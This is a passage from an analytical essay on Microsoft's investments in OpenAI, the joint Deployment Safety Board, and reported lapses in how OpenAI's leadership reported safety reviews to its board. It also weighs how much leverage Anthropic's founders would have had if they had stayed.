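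On 22 September 2020, three months before Dario Amodei resigned, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 and build the model into its own products. OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusively" and stressed that developers could still use GPT-3 through its API, for which it had received tens of thousands of applications. Both descriptions can be accurate, since other companies could send text to the model but only Microsoft got a licence to the technology behind it. OpenAI could cut off an API customer much more easily than it could cut off a licensee running GPT-3 on its own machines.

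Musk complained about the licence on Twitter. Altman texted him that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the least compromising way to get them, according to TechYes' *A Musk-Altman spat about Microsoft* (2026).

Altman's reason was competition. A laboratory that studied only small models would not have needed the billions, so the first two steps depend on OpenAI's choice to stay at the front of the field. But Anthropic's founders had made the same choice. Amodei had wanted all 10,000 of Microsoft's chips for GPT-3, and if he had stayed he would have wanted many more for its successor. He would have increased OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft while objecting to what Microsoft got in return.

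### What Microsoft thought it was buying

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Emails from the months between those investments, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, are the best evidence of how much power the money had bought.

On 28 April 2022 Altman sent Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a plan for reaching AGI and a proposal for a new deal. He explained that OpenAI valued computing power even more now that it had learned to use it to generate new knowledge and data. Nadella forwarded the documents to colleagues the same day with his first thoughts, which Internal Tech Emails' *OpenAI x Microsoft* reproduces. "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft," he wrote, referring to how IBM had let Microsoft, once its small software supplier, become the more important company. He was willing to keep paying for OpenAI's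 hardware and engineers, but in return he wanted full rights to its intellectual property and Microsoft staff working at every level of the technology, so that Microsoft could manage alone if it had to.

Two of his other ideas would have made life very difficult for anyone at OpenAI who wanted to slow down. Under the first, Microsoft would pay OpenAI's employees when they reached agreed milestones, so a manager who delayed a model would also have delayed her colleagues' pay. Under the second, OpenAI would shut down if nobody bought the technology or somebody else won the race. These were notes for a negotiation, and there is no sign that OpenAI accepted either term, but they show what an investor in Nadella's position would ask for.

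The same emails are the best evidence against the fourth step. Nadella estimated that Microsoft had funded 90 percent of OpenAI's hardware and operating costs to date. Yet in July he complained that "all the IP is with Open AI", that his AI business would lose $4 billion the following year, and that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny". If Nadella felt he lacked control despite funding that much, OpenAI's managers had more freedom in 2022 than the structural argument implies.

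Each company needed the other. OpenAI had promised to use only Microsoft's cloud and could not easily get computing power elsewhere. But Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft could not build a second supercomputer for its own researchers. He called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports.

Microsoft's position improved after that. By January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, was projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* quotes from the trial Nadella's boast that November that Microsoft had the staff, the computing power, the data and everything else it needed. He may have been exaggerating to calm customers while OpenAI was in chaos, but he could not plausibly have said it sixteen months earlier. Anyone hoping to resist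 Microsoft from inside OpenAI would have had a better chance before 2023.

### The Deployment Safety Board

After Anthropic's founders had left, OpenAI and Microsoft created one formal check on releases, a joint committee called the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) explains that the companies set up its procedures in 2021, before any law required them. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into a product. Staff prepared documents for the committee recording the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The committee reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran a separate review of each finished product.

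On paper, this was close to the veto over releases that Amodei had reportedly asked for a year earlier, although a joint committee held it rather than his own team. Three reported episodes suggest it was much weaker in practice.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the committee's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker's investigation. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting. OpenAI's lead counsel has disputed the allegations, Windows Central reports.

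That winter Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. At the 2026 trial Altman denied trying to deceive the board, and a busy chief executive could confuse a feature under review with an approved one. But the mistake made OpenAI look more careful than it was on the subject the directors had most reason to ask about.

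The last episode comes from sworn testimony by Mira Murati, who said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, apparently this same committee. His claim was incorrect, and when asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

Only the India test fits the structural argument well. If the report is right, Microsoft used the technology as it wanted despite OpenAI's advice. In the other two cases, Microsoft's money may have been a reason to hurry, but nobody has reported that Microsoft asked Altman to misstate what the committee or the lawyers had decided.

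OpenAI could also rush without pressure from Microsoft. In late 2023 it adopted a rule that let its board reverse executives' decisions about safety, ThePrint reported. The following spring, some of its safety staff felt pressured to rush tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date. Three people told reporters that OpenAI's own leaders had set the date, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, according to the Sun Journal.

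If Daniela Amodei had still been vice president of safety and policy, she would very likely have sat on the joint committee or managed the people who did, so she would have known that it had approved one feature, not three. She might not have had the access to tell the directors, but Altman would at least have had to make his claim in front of someone who could check it.

Even a veto might not have stopped the India test. Amodei reportedly wanted the power to block OpenAI's releases, but Microsoft ran this test in its own product. To stop it, he would have needed a clause in the contract or the chance to refuse before Microsoft had a working copy of GPT-4. By 2022 OpenAI had been training its models on Microsoft's computers for years, so he would have had to act early.

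### What a threat to leave was worth

The founders had no veto, so their main source of power was the threat to leave together and take the team that built GPT-3 with them. Suppose Altman compares the months OpenAI would lose by giving in with the months it would lose if they left, multiplied by the chance that they would really go. If they want a launch postponed by four months, he should agree whenever the expected loss from their leaving is more than four months.

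The numbers below are invented and treat every month of delay as equally costly.

| Situation | Chance they leave | Delay if they do | Expected loss | Does OpenAI agree to wait four months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020, threat not yet tested | 50% | 12 months | 6 months | Yes |
| They threatened before, OpenAI refused, and they stayed | 20% | 12 months | 2.4 months | No |
| OpenAI has hired people who can replace them | 50% | 4 months | 2 months | No |
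| Replacements hired, but a rich competitor offers the founders computers | 80% | 8 months | 6.4 months | Yes |

A threat to leave loses much of its value once someone refuses the demand behind it. Amodei's group made demands in 2020, OpenAI refused, and the group left, so they could not use the threat again. If they had stayed, Altman would have learned that he could refuse their demands without the group leaving. This is a serious problem for the scenario in which they stay without new powers, because that scenario begins with a refused demand.

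Publication also reduced what OpenAI stood to lose. The GPT-3 paper showed any good laboratory roughly how the model had been trained, but it left out a great deal. By 2022 Microsoft had had the paper for two years and a licence to GPT-3 for a year and a half, and Nadella was still asking for the "know how" and for his staff to work alongside OpenAI's engineers. The founders' practical experience would have kept some value long after their methods were public.

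Money weakened the threat faster. *Empire of AI* says interest in AI safety grew after the split, with funding exceeding $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, more than twice the earlier average. The newcomers took jobs at Anthropic but also "restocked OpenAI's Safety clan", as *Gods and Demons* puts it. Most of them could not have built GPT-3, but OpenAI could also hire engineers, and it built GPT-4 without the founders. Hao adds that scaling laws, code generation and training on human feedback all began as safety projects and later became the basis of OpenAI's products. Once those methods worked, people who didn't share the inventors' fears could continue developing them.

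The founders also started Anthropic with far less money. The company announced a first round of $124 million in May 2021, according to links Matuschak collected. Microsoft gave OpenAI about sixteen times as much that year.

OpenAI's staff made the same kind of threat in November 2023 and won, but they had Microsoft's backing. The morning after Altman's firing, Microsoft had a subsidiary ready to hire them and take over their shares, at a cost that one of OpenAI's co-founders put at about $25 billion. Employees would therefore have lost very little by leaving. Amodei's group had a Slack channel in 2020 and hoped to raise money, but it had no comparable offer. To make the threat work again in 2022, the group would have needed its own investor.

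### Could Microsoft have been an ally?

They might have found another backer, because Microsoft's rivals wanted what OpenAI had. Less than five years before ChatGPT, Microsoft's executives were arguing over whether to keep supporting OpenAI. Harry Shum had visited and seen no immediate breakthrough. Jason Zander worried that OpenAI would move to Amazon, criticise Microsoft's cloud in public and then produce "some big new innovation that is shared with our competition", as Sherwood News quotes him.

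The founders could have revived that fear. A Microsoft executive who heard in 2022 that the people behind GPT-3 were talking to Amazon would have had good reason to call Altman and tell him to settle with them. Nadella later testified that Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI, and much of that reliance was on a small number of researchers. The threat would have been believable, since Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic in 2023. In this case Microsoft's money would have given the founders more leverage. But founders who used Amazon to win an argument about safety would have owed Amazon something afterwards.

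Microsoft also had reason to be cautious, because it had far more to lose from a scandal than a start-up did. It released Bing Chat, its GPT-4 search assistant, in stages and limited the number of replies in each conversation, because long exchanges tended to drift. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, had worried about whether the nonprofit's donors had agreed to the for-profit partnership, but he proposed the investment anyway to keep Microsoft competitive, according to *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). The India test also suggests that Microsoft, though careful about many things, did not like to fall behind. A safety manager at OpenAI could therefore have relied on its help only when a delay posed little competitive risk.

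Key staff had stopped or delayed OpenAI's plans before. Employees who talked of resigning apparently ended the countries plan, and Amodei's safety team reportedly held up Microsoft's first investment for several months. Both happened before Microsoft's larger investments. After 2021, everyone in the company would have known that a group holding up a model was wasting some of the most expensive computers in the world.

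A different chief executive could have used the same money differently. Nadella's complaints in 2022 suggest that OpenAI could still refuse much of what Microsoft wanted, and nothing in the structure required Altman to tell directors that three features had passed. Another leader might have been more worried about Microsoft's power. According to texts published by Internal Tech Emails, Altman asked Murati on the weekend of his firing whether Microsoft should buy OpenAI outright, and whether that "would provide the governance the board wants". He was improvising in a crisis, but Amodei, who had fought over a merger clause in 2019, would have been very unlikely to suggest it.

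### Structure or Altman?

Microsoft's money explains the direction OpenAI took better than Altman's character does. Under any chief executive who wanted to build the largest models, OpenAI would have needed billions, sold access to its technology and had more and more to lose from delay. Anthropic's founders went through the same thing at their own company, with a chief executive they trusted. The pressure did not depend on Microsoft in particular. In 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud, but by then OpenAI had other investors with their own expectations.

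Altman's character explains why the checks failed better than Microsoft's money does. The joint committee had procedures and at least once declined to approve two features. But it could protect OpenAI's directors only if someone told them the truth about its decisions. An honest report would not have lost OpenAI any computers and would have delayed it by a few weeks at most.

If the founders had stayed without new powers, Altman would probably have driven them out before Microsoft's money could sideline them. Their quarrel with him was already bad enough in 2020 to make them leave, while the money would have reduced their influence gradually, mostly after the $10 billion investment in 2023. The money would still have made it easier for him to let them go.

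If they had stayed on their own terms, Microsoft's money would have been the bigger obstacle. A direct line to the board would have solved most of the problem of Altman's reports, and a veto would have covered OpenAI's launches. Neither would have bound Microsoft, which had its own licence, search engine and view of the risks. Amodei would have had to get the veto written into the 2021 or 2023 agreement. He would have had a fair chance in 2021, because Microsoft still needed his team. By 2023 Nadella was asking for control in return for $10 billion, and OpenAI would have had to give up something valuable to keep a safety veto that applied to Bing.

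If the founders had left later, the date would have mattered just as much. A walkout in 2021 would have hurt OpenAI badly and frightened Microsoft while it was deciding whether to invest again. After Microsoft's $10 billion arrived, OpenAI could have replaced most of them within months, and Microsoft would have had the rights and staff to continue the work.
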